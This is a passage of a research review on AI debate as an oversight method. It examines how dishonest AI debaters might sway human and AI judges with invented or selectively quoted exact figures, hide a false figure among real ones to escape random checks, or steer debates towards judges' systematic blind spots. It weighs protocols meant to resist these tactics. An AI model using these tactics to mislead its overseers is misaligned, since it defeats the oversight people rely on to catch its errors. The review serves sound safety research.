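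AI judges and people share some weaknesses, such as letting the order of the arguments affect their verdicts. Feng and colleagues found that people's preferences were also inconsistent in about a third of comparisons on complex tasks. However, Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but not most AI judges. Research on expressions of doubt suggests another difference, which is particularly important for studying how judges respond to uncertain estimates.

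Researchers who use AI judges to study whether exact figures sway people need judges that make the same mistakes as people. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the demographic profiles and beliefs of human participants. After reading debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. Developers who want correct verdicts would prefer the AI judges, but the judges' higher accuracy does not make them better substitutes for people.

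To substitute for tests on people, tests on AI judges must at least rank protocols in the same order. Suppose exact figures shift AI verdicts by 2 percentage points under one protocol and 6 under another, but shift human verdicts by 12 and 4. Researchers who tested only AI judges would choose the first protocol, even though exact figures shift human verdicts three times as much under it as under the second.

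Liu and colleagues selected debates that had swayed AI models and found that they swayed people too, which is some evidence that AI judges can help find arguments that sway people. However, people never read the versions that had failed to sway the models, so we can't tell from this experiment how many effective manipulations the selection missed. This could be a serious problem when debates use exact figures. If strong AI judges rarely respond to added detail, as Zhou and colleagues' results suggest, they would reject most of those debates before anyone read them.

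Researchers could test how well AI judges predict human reactions to figures by showing people and AI judges the same debates in exact and rounded versions, including versions that didn't sway the AI judges. AI judges could read thousands of debates cheaply, while a few hundred people read a random sample. That sample would be large enough to detect an effect like the one in the detective debates, but not a difference of only a point or two between people and AI judges.

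## Which rules for debaters keep unsupported figures from winning?

A rule for debaters can work even if the judge still favors exact figures, but it has to make an invented figure a worse bet than an honest one. In the earlier example, where a debater who is caught loses outright, the rule had to catch more than three in eight invented figures. Designers can require a checked source for every figure, let the opponent have the accuracy of one figure settled immediately, score the probabilities that debaters state, or limit how figures are presented. Researchers have tested automated checkers on altered figures, but those tests did not include whole debates. The evidence for the other rules comes from work on other kinds of claims or from mathematical proofs.

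### A checked source for every figure

The most direct rule is that a figure counts only if the debater attaches the passage or calculation behind it and someone confirms the match. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used an early version of this rule for quotations. As in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters argued about science fiction stories that the judge could not see. A program searched the story for any text a debater put in quotation tags, marking exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified. Judges were instructed to trust only verified quotes. Human judges chose the right answer in 88% of debates, compared with 78% of consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

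With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and it was highest when they could quote but not argue, because free prose gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite the marks. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence, noting that without it a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

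In the software debate, a quotation check would cover the log's failure counts but not the "4.3%", so the debater would also have to attach the calculation, (300 − 287) / 300, for a program to redo. The debater could still pass both checks while quoting the log selectively. If the change really removes a tenth of failures, batches of 10,000 runs will average 270 failures each. But if the team ran five such batches, there is a 57% chance that at least one shows 287 failures or more, and the debater could quote only that batch.

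A later design, *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), extends the idea from quotations to numbers. A language model has to tie each number to a record in a database, and a separate program displays a mark if the two match under a stated policy. A strict policy requires equality, a looser one accepts 6% for a recorded 5.7%, and another accepts nearby values only if the text includes a word such as "about". The model cannot fake the mark, because the program adds it and ignores anything the model writes about its own reliability. Solatorio proves that an invented value cannot receive a mark, but does not test how the marks affect readers.

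The guarantee is only that a figure matches the record. The record may be wrong, and a figure that matches it exactly can still be more precise than the data support, as 4.3% is. Numbers with no record behind them also appear unmarked, and the AI judges that believed unverified quotes might believe these too. A debate protocol could block such numbers, but that would also stop an honest expert from saying "about a third" based on experience rather than a database.

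Requiring debaters to cite sources achieves little if nobody checks the citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten AI systems cited and found that 3% to 13% of them had probably never existed. Giving more citations did not make them more reliable. In a second set of questions, GPT-5.1 gave 46 addresses per answer, of which 8.5% did not work, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, of which 4.2% did not work. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of broken ones fell below 1%. Testing links takes little effort, but it shows only that a page exists, and a debater could still link to a real page that never mentions the debater's figure.

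### Do automated checkers notice a wrong number?

Someone or something still has to compare the figure with the source. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested whether AI models can do this. They took true claims from fact-checking sites, made them false by changing the numbers, and gave the models the correct evidence. For example, one claim put US unemployment at "six percent", while the evidence gave 3.5% for February 2020. The table shows how often three models gave the right verdict. The second and third are differently trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

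| | True claims accepted | Changed number in another format rejected | Changed range rejected | Random number rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78% | 86% | 93% | 90% |
| Small model trained on unaltered claims only | 96% | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| Small model trained on altered claims too | 93% | 96% | 96% | 99.5% |

GPT-5.4 Pro averaged only 74% across all the tests, but two unusual alterations lowered its average: replacing digits with "#" symbols and making numbers negative. It caught most ordinary changes. The middle row is more worrying for anyone building a checker. The model trained on ordinary fact-checks was excellent at accepting true claims but missed almost all wrong numbers, perhaps because it had learned to recognise true claims from everything but the number.

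These results come from edits that nobody chose to fool the checker. A debater in training would gradually find edits that the checker misses. The models also received the right evidence, whereas a checker in a debate may have to find the log line itself.

If the judge rules against any debater whose figure fails a check, a checker that rejects too many true figures would lead honest debaters to stop giving exact ones. Suppose the checker catches 90% of invented figures. The swayed judge from the earlier examples then sides with a debater who invents a figure in 0.48 × 0.10, or about 5%, of debates, well below the 30% that the debater would win with a round number. But if the checker also rejects 22% of true figures, as GPT-5.4 Pro did with true claims, a debater who is right and gives a real exact figure wins 0.84 × 0.78, or 66%, compared with 70% for a round number. To avoid discouraging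 exact figures, the checker must wrongly reject fewer than one true figure in six. The small model trained on altered claims meets that standard, with 7%.

### When checking some claims makes the verdict worse

Checks take time, so a protocol might test only a few figures in each debate. A debater can then hide an invented figure among real ones. If the judge has one figure checked at random, a debater who gives one real figure and one invented figure gets caught half the time. With three real figures and one invented figure, the rate drops to a quarter. The debater now wins 0.48 × 0.75, or 36%, of debates, which makes inventing the figure worthwhile again. In the software debate, the debater could add the real numbers of modules tested, releases and bug reports to make the invented figure less likely to be checked.

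Checking that a figure is true also doesn't show whether it matters. Suppose the debater who is right quotes the real overall drop of 31.7%, and the opponent quotes a real 4.3% drop in one module. A checker that wrongly rejects 22% of true figures will pass exactly one of the two in 34% of debates, and that figure is equally likely to be either debater's. A judge who sides with the debater whose figure passed will be right half the time in those debates. If the judge would otherwise be right 70% of the time, the checks lower overall accuracy to 63%.

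Real evidence can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Beyond Detection*, by Han, Ma and colleagues, tested a system in which teams of AI agents debated whether news claims were true while looking up passages on Wikipedia. On 448 recent claims, the system was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.1% for a similar system without the lookups. People who saw no explanation judged a set of false claims correctly 59.6% of the time, but those who read the system's mistaken explanations of the same claims were correct only 42.0% of the time. A professional fact-check raised accuracy to 81.2%, but adding the mistaken explanation beside it lowered accuracy to 68.0%. The explanations contained all kinds of evidence, so the drop can't be attributed to figures.

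### Settling one figure before the debate goes on

A protocol can let the opponent choose which figure to check, rather than picking one at random. The judge settles that point before anyone says more, and the result decides the debate or at least counts heavily. The opponent can usually identify the weakest figure more reliably than a random draw would.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that the number of human judgements a debate needs can stay fixed however long the argument is. One debater writes out the whole argument step by step, the other points to a step that is wrong, and a person judges only that step. In their example, a legal contract, the person would read only a few sentences. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by counting how many bits of the transcript the judge has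 to inspect. However, someone must write out every step in enough detail for a person to judge it. For the 4.3%, that means listing every test run and its result, and showing how the percentage was calculated from them.

If the debater leaves the steps out and only splits the claim into parts when challenged, the opponent may be unable to find the false part. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so at least one range must contain a factor, but finding it could take longer than either of them has. The opponent will probably pick a range with no factors, and the liar will survive the challenge. A debater could protect a false percentage in the same way, with an elaborate statistical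 analysis that has one bad adjustment among thousands.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses such obfuscated arguments with a protocol that does not require the opponent to find the flaw. The prover splits the claim into parts, and the estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then choose a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. With ten ranges, one of which hides a factor nobody can find, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of being the false one. The prover has to pick blindly and will usually pick a true range, for which the estimator was off by 10 percentage points. After the next split, the error shrinks to about one point. Because the prover's reward depends on the size of the error, the prover gets almost nothing for an argument that neither side can check.

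The same rule can defeat a correct argument. If a conclusion needs all ten of its steps to be true, an estimator who gives each step a 5% chance of being wrong can give the conclusion up to a 50% chance of being wrong. The proof therefore requires the prover to have a *stable* argument, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number that measures how fragile the argument is. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision fixes this. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true.

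*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the opponent object that an argument is fragile, meaning too sensitive to small errors. The first debater splits the claim into parts and states which are true. The opponent then either disputes one part or wins by showing that the argument is fragile. Suppose a debater argues that most published papers support a claim by saying that two thirds of them do. If most actually don't, at least a quarter of the papers counted as supportive must be miscounted. One random check of those papers has at least a 25% chance of finding a miscounted one, and eleven checks have a 96% chance. If the debater instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single miscounted paper would reverse the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50.

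The software dispute has the same structure. Suppose both sides accept that 300 of 10,000 runs failed before the change, and the judge can look up any single run made after it. The two sides still disagree about whether failures fell by at least a tenth, to 270 or fewer.

| Claimed failures after the change | Claimed drop | Misreported runs needed to make the debater's answer wrong | Chance that one random check finds one |
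|---|---|---|---|
| 287 | 4.3% | 17 of the 287 reported failures | 5.9% |
| 205 | 31.7% | 66 of the 9,795 reported passes | 0.7% |
| 269 | 10.3% | 2 of the 9,731 reported passes | 0.02% |

About 50 random checks would probably expose a false 4.3%, and about 440 would probably expose a false 31.7%. The opponent could reject the 10.3% as too sensitive, because two mistakes in 9,731 runs would reverse the verdict. Rejecting it would be unfair to a debater whose count was correct, but it would also help keep debaters from winning only because of a figure's last digit. The decimals make no difference in the other two rows, where "about 4%" and "about a third" would support the same verdict.

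Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do this with substantially fewer checks if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers one question at a time. The number of checks multiplies with each level of splitting. At ρ = 4, three levels need about 190 runs of the protocol for a 95% chance of catching a lie. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 final claims that splitting into 99 parts at each of three levels would produce.

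These protocols exist mainly as proofs. The nearest practical test is *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), in which one AI model defended an answer with three to five sub-claims and a weaker model challenged the most suspicious one. The weaker model could then accept the answer, reject it or challenge again. On difficult science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and Claude Haiku 4.5 checking, the weaker model accepted 77% of answers without revision. Of those, 84% were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the other answers. On the even harder questions of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, acceptance was a poor guide to whether an answer was right for some pairs of models, and sometimes the rejected answers were right more often than the accepted ones. The checker has to know enough to recognise a bad sub-claim, and an AI judge that has never seen the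 log cannot tell whether 4.3% is one.

It also seems to matter who raises a challenge and what the judge can learn from it. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. In Elasky and colleagues' coding debates, useful critics gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. An opponent in the software debate would do better to name a run recorded incorrectly in the log than to ask whether the debater is sure about the 4.3%.

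A challenge can backfire if the figure is true but misleading, like the 4.3% drop in one module. The judge will confirm the figure, and the debater who cited it will look more reliable. The protocol must therefore also let debaters dispute inferences, such as the step from one module to the whole program. It also needs a penalty for failed challenges, since the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to quibble over correct solutions.

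### Scoring stated probabilities

A scoring rule punishes exaggeration without anyone having to spot it during the debate. Suppose the protocol applies the Brier score to the probability that each debater states, and one debater's answer has a 60% chance of being right. The expected penalties for claiming 90% and for claiming 60% are

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

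If the true chance is p and the debater claims q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The debater can't change the first term, and the second is zero only for an honest claim. Because the second term is a square, it is large for large exaggerations but tiny for small ones. If the true chance is 60%, claiming 65% adds only 0.0025 and claiming 61% adds 0.0001, so the rule does little to discourage false precision in the probability itself.

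A scoring rule for stated probabilities doesn't apply directly to a figure such as 4.3%, but the protocol could require debaters to state the probability that the log shows a drop between 4.25% and 4.35%. A debater who has read the log can say 99%. One who invented the figure might have a 2% chance of being right, and would expect a penalty of 0.79 for claiming 90%, compared with 0.02 for an honest answer. "About 4%" would be easier to defend, since it covers more values. A rule like this would penalize debaters for each decimal place they can't support, so it would address unsupported figures more directly than a general penalty for overconfidence. It wouldn't penalize figures that are true but irrelevant.

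The score can be calculated only once the outcome is known. For the software change, someone can run the tests, but doing so for every question would make debate unnecessary. They could instead run the tests for a random sample of debates and increase the penalty. If they test one debate in twenty, each penalty must be twenty times as large to have the same expected effect. For a question such as whether an AI system's plan would be safe in ten years, no sample can be scored in time to train the debaters.

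A reward for winning also competes with the penalty, as it did for the advisors who wanted the same client. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, and claiming 90% instead of 60% raises the debater's chance of winning by 18 percentage points, which is what an exact figure did for a debater on the wrong side in the earlier example. The exaggeration then brings an expected gain of 0.18 and costs 0.09, so it pays. Doubling the penalty makes 90% break even, but it does not make the debater honest. If the chance of winning rises steadily with the stated probability, and the protocol multiplies the Brier penalty by λ, the debater does best by claiming

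q = p + 0.3 / λ

That is 90% when λ is 1, 75% when it is 2, and still 65% when it is 6. As long as the debater is rewarded for winning and confidence helps it win, some exaggeration remains worthwhile.

Prover-estimator debate comes closest to avoiding both difficulties. In its last round, a person judges one small claim, and this judgement takes the place of an outcome. The estimator's payoff depends on whether the prover can find an error in its probabilities, so it isn't trying to seem confident. If the chance that the claim is true is 60% and the estimator says 90%, a prover that replies "too high" gains 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 from the estimator on average. If the estimator says 60%, neither "too high" nor "too low" gains anything on average. Provided the prover can tell which way the estimator is wrong, the estimator's average loss is proportional to its error. It therefore loses 0.05 by claiming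 65%, which is twenty times the penalty under the Brier score.

The weak point is the person who gives the final verdict, because if exact figures sway that person too, the estimator will learn to predict the swayed verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest ways to test the idea with language models, such as comparing the probabilities that two models assign to each step of an argument, but their own results are theoretical.

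### Rounding, ranges and caps

The last group of rules limits how a debater may present a figure, without testing whether the figure is true. A protocol could require debaters to round every figure to the precision the evidence supports, or to give a range. Both requirements need a calculation that the debater does not control. For the software change, the calculation could be based on the log. With 300 failures before the change and 287 after it, the 95% range for the true effect is roughly a 12% rise in failures to a 19% fall. With 205 failures after the change instead, the range is a fall of 18% to 43%.

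Here the judge learns more from the ranges than from the exact figures. The debater who says "4.3%" has to reveal that the data don't show whether failures fell by a tenth, while the range around 31.7% lies entirely above a tenth. But a range alone omits the best estimate, and the judge needs to know that a 32% fall is more likely than a 19% fall. If debaters choose their own ranges, they have a reason to make them too narrow, because listeners often prefer a narrow range even when it misses the true value. The protocol would then also have to score the ranges, which again requires knowing the outcomes.

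Rounding removes other information. If the failures are a complete count and not a sample, a debater needs to be able to say that they dropped by 10.3%, because "about 10%" is not precise enough to answer the question. Friedman and colleagues found that even rounding to seven levels made the best forecasters noticeably less accurate. Rounding also makes carelessly invented figures harder to detect. If there were 300 failures at first, every possible drop is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, so 4.3% is possible (13 out of 300) but 4.5% is not. Only about 30% of percentages with one decimal place pass this test. A careful debater who invents a figure would choose one that passes, but if debaters only have to say "about 5%", nobody can catch even a careless one.

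When a rule requires debaters to round their figures, automated checkers can wrongly reject honest claims. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) made true claims less precise but still true, for instance by changing "25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent". GPT-4o accepted 80% of the original claims but only 55% of those restated as ranges, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, fell from 83% to 44%. GPT-5 fell only from 76% to 73%, so the problem may be fading. A protocol that requires ranges and checks them automatically should still be tested on true ranges first, because it could penalise debaters for following its rules.

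Debate experiments often limit the length of arguments, mostly because longer ones tend to win. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, favoured debaters told to write longer arguments, so they asked for about 100 words and discarded any argument under 70 or over 150. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 persuasion experiments, limits on length and speed removed the AI's lead over coached human debaters. Neither study separated the effect of figures from that of other content, so the case for capping figures in particular is an inference.

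A cap also removes true evidence, and it makes each choice of evidence matter more, because a debater allowed only two figures uses up half the allowance on one poor choice. In the debates of Khan and colleagues, human judges who picked the wrong answer most often did so because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes.

Capping the number of figures may be more useful than capping words, because it stops debaters from giving so many figures that a random check would probably miss an invented one. If each debater may give only two figures and the judge has one of the two checked at random, a single invented figure gets caught half the time, which is enough to deter invention if getting caught means losing the debate. The cap makes it harder to argue a case that consists of many small pieces, such as a change that prevents a few failures in each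 of eleven modules. The debater could give the total instead, as long as the attached calculation lists the eleven counts and is exempt from the cap.

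## What helps a judge discount an unsupported figure?

Rules for debaters depend on something outside the debate, such as a log to check or an outcome to score. A protocol that has neither can still include aids meant to change how the judge interprets figures. Some aids make judges trust all advice less, while others help them tell good advice from bad. Both kinds reduce the number of false figures a judge accepts, so they are easy to confuse. If the swayed judge from the earlier example learned to ignore all exact figures, correct verdicts would rise from 68% to only 70%, compared with 80% if the judge learned which exact figures to believe.

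### Less trust or better-placed trust?

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three aids on 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar (403) and jellybeans in another (856). They answered each question on their own, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong half the time, and the advice on the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

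One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw coloured highlighting on the words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. The last group saw the reasoning without the answer, so for the jars they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves.

The table shows how often people followed advice that would have improved their answer and advice that would not. For the jars, "followed" means they moved more than halfway to the advised number. The d′ values, calculated from these percentages, measure how well people told the two kinds of advice apart.

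| | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Logic: d′ | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Jars: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | 80% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | 74% | 53% | 0.57 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 80% | 58% | 0.64 |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 45% | 45% | 0.00 |

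On the logic questions, the reminder seems to have helped people decide when to follow the advice. On the jars, people who saw it followed both good and bad advice slightly less often and were no better at telling them apart. Removing the final number made people follow bad estimates less, but they then followed good and bad ones equally often. The drop in following good estimates is clearest when any movement towards an estimate counts as following it. By that measure, the share of good estimates followed fell from 91% to 67%.

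Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. This ratio can rise just because people become more reluctant to follow any advice. Someone who distinguishes good advice from bad with a d′ of 0.5 and follows 80% of good advice will follow 63% of bad advice, a ratio of 1.26. If the same person follows only 30% of good advice, they will follow 15% of bad advice, and the ratio rises to 1.96 even though their d′ is unchanged.

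Even by this measure, only the reminder on the logic questions had a statistically significant benefit. Bo and colleagues made twelve such comparisons without correcting for their number. If none of the aids worked and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result.

The experiment did not vary how exact the advised numbers were. The closest it came to hiding a debater's exact figure was the version without a final number, which is like telling the judge that failures went from 300 to 287 but leaving out the "4.3%". Relative to their first attempt, people took nearly twice as long on the jars with that version as with plain advice.

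### An estimate before the debate begins

A judge who has already made an estimate can see how far a debater's figure is moving it. Bo and colleagues count a first estimate as an aid in itself, but everyone in the jar experiment made one, so the experiment can't measure how much it helped. It does show that a first estimate is weak protection. In 61% of cases where the advised number would not improve their answer, people given plain advice still moved more than halfway towards it. Across all groups, people adopted the advised number almost completely in about a third of cases. Their average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it. It would have been 29.0% if they had always chosen the better of the two numbers.

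Schweickart found that people reject a number more often when they can see their own earlier estimate, so it may help to keep the judge's estimate on the screen. The estimate must be of the quantity in dispute, because an opening probability for each answer, as in Michael and colleagues' debates, can't be compared with "4.3%". In the software debate, the judge could first write down the usual reduction in failures from this kind of change.

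This aid can also worsen people's tendency to give good advice too little weight. A judge who has committed to an estimate of 20% may reject a true figure of 4.3% as readily as an invented one.

### Reasons for doubt, warnings and training

Listing reasons why a figure might be wrong can also help a judge discount it. If an anchor works by bringing to mind facts that fit it, the list should counter this by making the judge think of conflicting facts. However, the key results behind that explanation have failed to replicate, which weakens the theoretical case for the exercise.

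The reasons for doubting a figure may also be too general to help. A judge might note that the two batches of test runs could differ by chance, or that the team could have picked a favourable batch. Both doubts apply equally to a real 4.3% and an invented one. A more specific exercise is to ask, "Would I rule the same way if this debater had said 'about a twentieth'?" If the answer is no, and the question doesn't depend on the decimal, the judge is giving the precision too much weight.

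General warnings have often failed to help. They did not reliably weaken anchoring in Röseler's replications, and learning of the bank's conflict of interest did not make investors more resistant to the fund chatbot. Warnings can also fail with AI judges. Kenton and colleagues instructed their judge to ignore persuasive language, but the model trained without a critic still learned to win approval with an authoritative tone.

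Warnings may also become less effective with repetition. Bo and colleagues showed each person their warning only four times, and they expect people who see the same message constantly to stop reading it. They suggest showing warnings only where errors are especially likely. A judge who reads hundreds of debates would probably need such selective warnings.

The best evidence that people can learn to resist precise figures comes from the estate agents, who distrusted overly exact prices even for yachts. But they developed this distrust over years of negotiation rather than in a short course. Judges trained to be this suspicious could penalise a debater who quotes an exact figure correctly from the log.

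### Asking where a number came from

A checklist can direct the judge's attention from how a figure sounds to what supports it. Kenton and colleagues gave their AI judge a rule of this kind for mathematics. A solution may use standard undergraduate results without proof, but the judge must mark it as incorrect if it relies on an advanced theorem, a paper or a competition solution without proving the result. The stated reason is that the writer might cite results that don't exist.

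The equivalent rule for figures would be to disregard any number whose source the judge can't see. A checklist that required only an explanation would reward debaters for inventing one. The car salespeople, for example, raised their offers after hearing an explanation they couldn't check.

A strict rule also rejects some good arguments, such as honest estimates based on experience. In mathematics, it rejects a correct solution that cites a real theorem without proving it, and the judge must decide which theorems are standard.

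Looking for concrete evidence doesn't always lead a judge to the right answer. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, judges who relied on physical evidence did better overall. But in one of the four stories, 12 of the 19 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 31 of the 41 who cited something else. That difference could be due to chance, but a debater can also choose concrete evidence that points to the wrong answer.

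A judge must also be able to use the checklist. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that debate improved on their baselines when the weaker judge was above a certain capability level. Telling a judge to ask how much a count of 287 failures might vary by chance does little good if the judge can't work out the answer.

### Feedback on verdicts and on advisors

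Telling judges whether each verdict was right would barely reveal a preference for exact figures, because exact figures lower the swayed judge's accuracy by only two points, too little to notice from experience. The preference is much easier to see in a count of how often the judge chose the side with the exact figure. If that side is right half the time, the swayed judge picks it in 66% of debates. After 60 practice debates, the judge could be told, "You sided with the exact figure 40 times, and it was right 30 times." An unbiased judge would side with it that often less than 1% of the time. After 20 debates, the expected count of 13 would be weak evidence of a preference, because an unbiased judge would reach it 13% of the time.

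Practice debates need known answers, and judges may learn a rule from them that fails elsewhere. For example, if the exact figure were wrong in most practice debates, judges would learn to distrust exact figures in general.

Judges can also develop useful habits without instruction. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges typically ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to penalise lies heavily. A dishonest debater can try to exploit this habit by convincing the judge that the honest one lied.

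Showing the judge each advisor's record works better for consultancy than for debate. If two copies of one model argue for opposite answers, assigned at random, each copy will have been right about half the time. A more useful record would show how often the model's exact figures matched their sources when checked. But Jones and colleagues found that a good record makes an advisor more persuasive when it is wrong, so a debater could build up its record with accurate but unimportant figures and then invent the one that decides the verdict.

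UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* asks whether people can judge AI experts as they judge human ones, by tone, confidence or the "crispness" of a message. Judges with enough feedback might discover such signals, but a debater would learn to imitate them during training.

### What voting cancels

A panel of judges corrects mistakes that its members make independently. Suppose each judge sides with the wrong debater 30% of the time, as the judge in the earlier example does when both sides use round numbers. A majority of nine is wrong only if at least five of them err in the same debate:

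P(at least 5 of 9 wrong) = Σ C(9, i) × 0.3^i × 0.7^(9 − i) ≈ 0.10, for i from 5 to 9

The panel is therefore right in 90% of debates, compared with 70% for one judge. But if the wrong side gives an exact figure, all nine judges read it, and it sways them in the same direction. The table shows how often the majority is right. The last row assumes judges slightly more swayed than the one in the earlier example.

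| | One judge | 9 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides use round numbers | 70% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| The wrong side is exact, and each judge picks it 48% of the time | 52% | 55% | 66% |
| The wrong side is exact, and each judge picks it 52% of the time | 48% | 45% | 34% |

A larger panel is slightly more accurate as long as each judge is right more often than not. If the figure makes each judge wrong more often than right, every additional judge makes the panel less accurate.

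Exact figures also reduce a panel's accuracy more than a single judge's. When the side using exact figures is right half the time, a panel of nine judges swayed by them reaches the correct verdict in 77% of debates, 13 percentage points lower than with round numbers. A single judge's accuracy falls by only 2 points.

*Odds Law* (2026) states the general result. Let S stand for everything that the judges have in common, such as the wording they all read, and p(S) for the chance that each of them is then right. As the number of judges grows,

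P(majority wrong) → P(p(S) < ½)

If the wrong side has an exact figure in a quarter of debates, and the figure always lowers each judge's chance of being right to below one half, even the largest panel will get that quarter wrong, and adding judges will help only in the other debates.

### How much AI judges have in common

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine language models from seven families shared their mistakes. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

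effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. However many similar judges join, it can't exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item on average. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% for equally accurate independent judges. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single model did almost as well as the panel on this set and better on two others, but identifying that model requires knowing the right answers.

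Human annotators' errors overlapped less, with the same measure giving between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across the three sets. But the measure can't reveal an error that most people make, because Kohli's answer key was the majority view. If most people preferred exact figures, that preference would count as correct under such a key.

Other tests also suggest that AI judges tend to err in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a different kind of automated judge had been confidently wrong, and the median verdict of three strong language models repeated the wrong answer in 82 of them. The answer key may be wrong in some of these cases, which would make agreement among judges look like shared error. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best judges all leaned toward accepting wrong solutions, which accounted for 60% to 65% of their mistakes.

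Unanimity among advisers can be misleading when their errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. When the hidden factor behind their answers had a correlation of 0.5 between advisers, all 14 were wrong about once in 67 questions.

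Discussion can spread an error among judges who would otherwise have outvoted it. Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to discuss a case and agree on a verdict. Panels in which most members started with a correct general belief were right 92.6% of the time before discussion and 81.9% after it. With human judges, Carro and colleagues got their best results by weighting votes by confidence. That could backfire if an exact figure also makes judges more confident. In Bo and colleagues' logic task, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or ignored advice than when they chose correctly.

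### Debaters who look for the judge's blind spot

These calculations treat debaters as running into the judge's errors by chance, but Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters will seek them out. Supervising AI is a hard case of the principal-agent problem in economics, because people must oversee systems more capable than they are while seeing only a fraction of the systems' work. If the judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer the argument towards the topics where those errors occur.

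Suppose a judge errs on only one ordinary question in 200, always because a false exact figure seems more convincing than a true round one. If a trained debater can turn a third of all disputes into questions of that kind, the judge will be wrong in about a third of debates.

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, because a debater then can't persuade most of them by exploiting a single weakness. If the jurors share a bias, voting can amplify it, as in the last row of the table above. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) develop this argument for recursive debates, in which debaters repeatedly split a claim until the judge can rule on a small part. They also argue that juries must withstand the worst claims that debaters could steer towards, not just average ones. Carro and colleagues acknowledge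 that their own experiments, which used fixed statements for each side, tested only average cases.

A useful jury for assessing exact figures would include people who react to them differently. Amateurs and experienced negotiators responded in opposite ways to prices stated to the cent, so mixing the two might cancel part of the effect, while mixing only ages or nationalities might not. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision and call the psychology of these judgements strikingly under-examined.

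### Designing for errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate designed to tolerate a biased judge. The proposal assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the judge's answers with any he likes, on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every such set of replacements.

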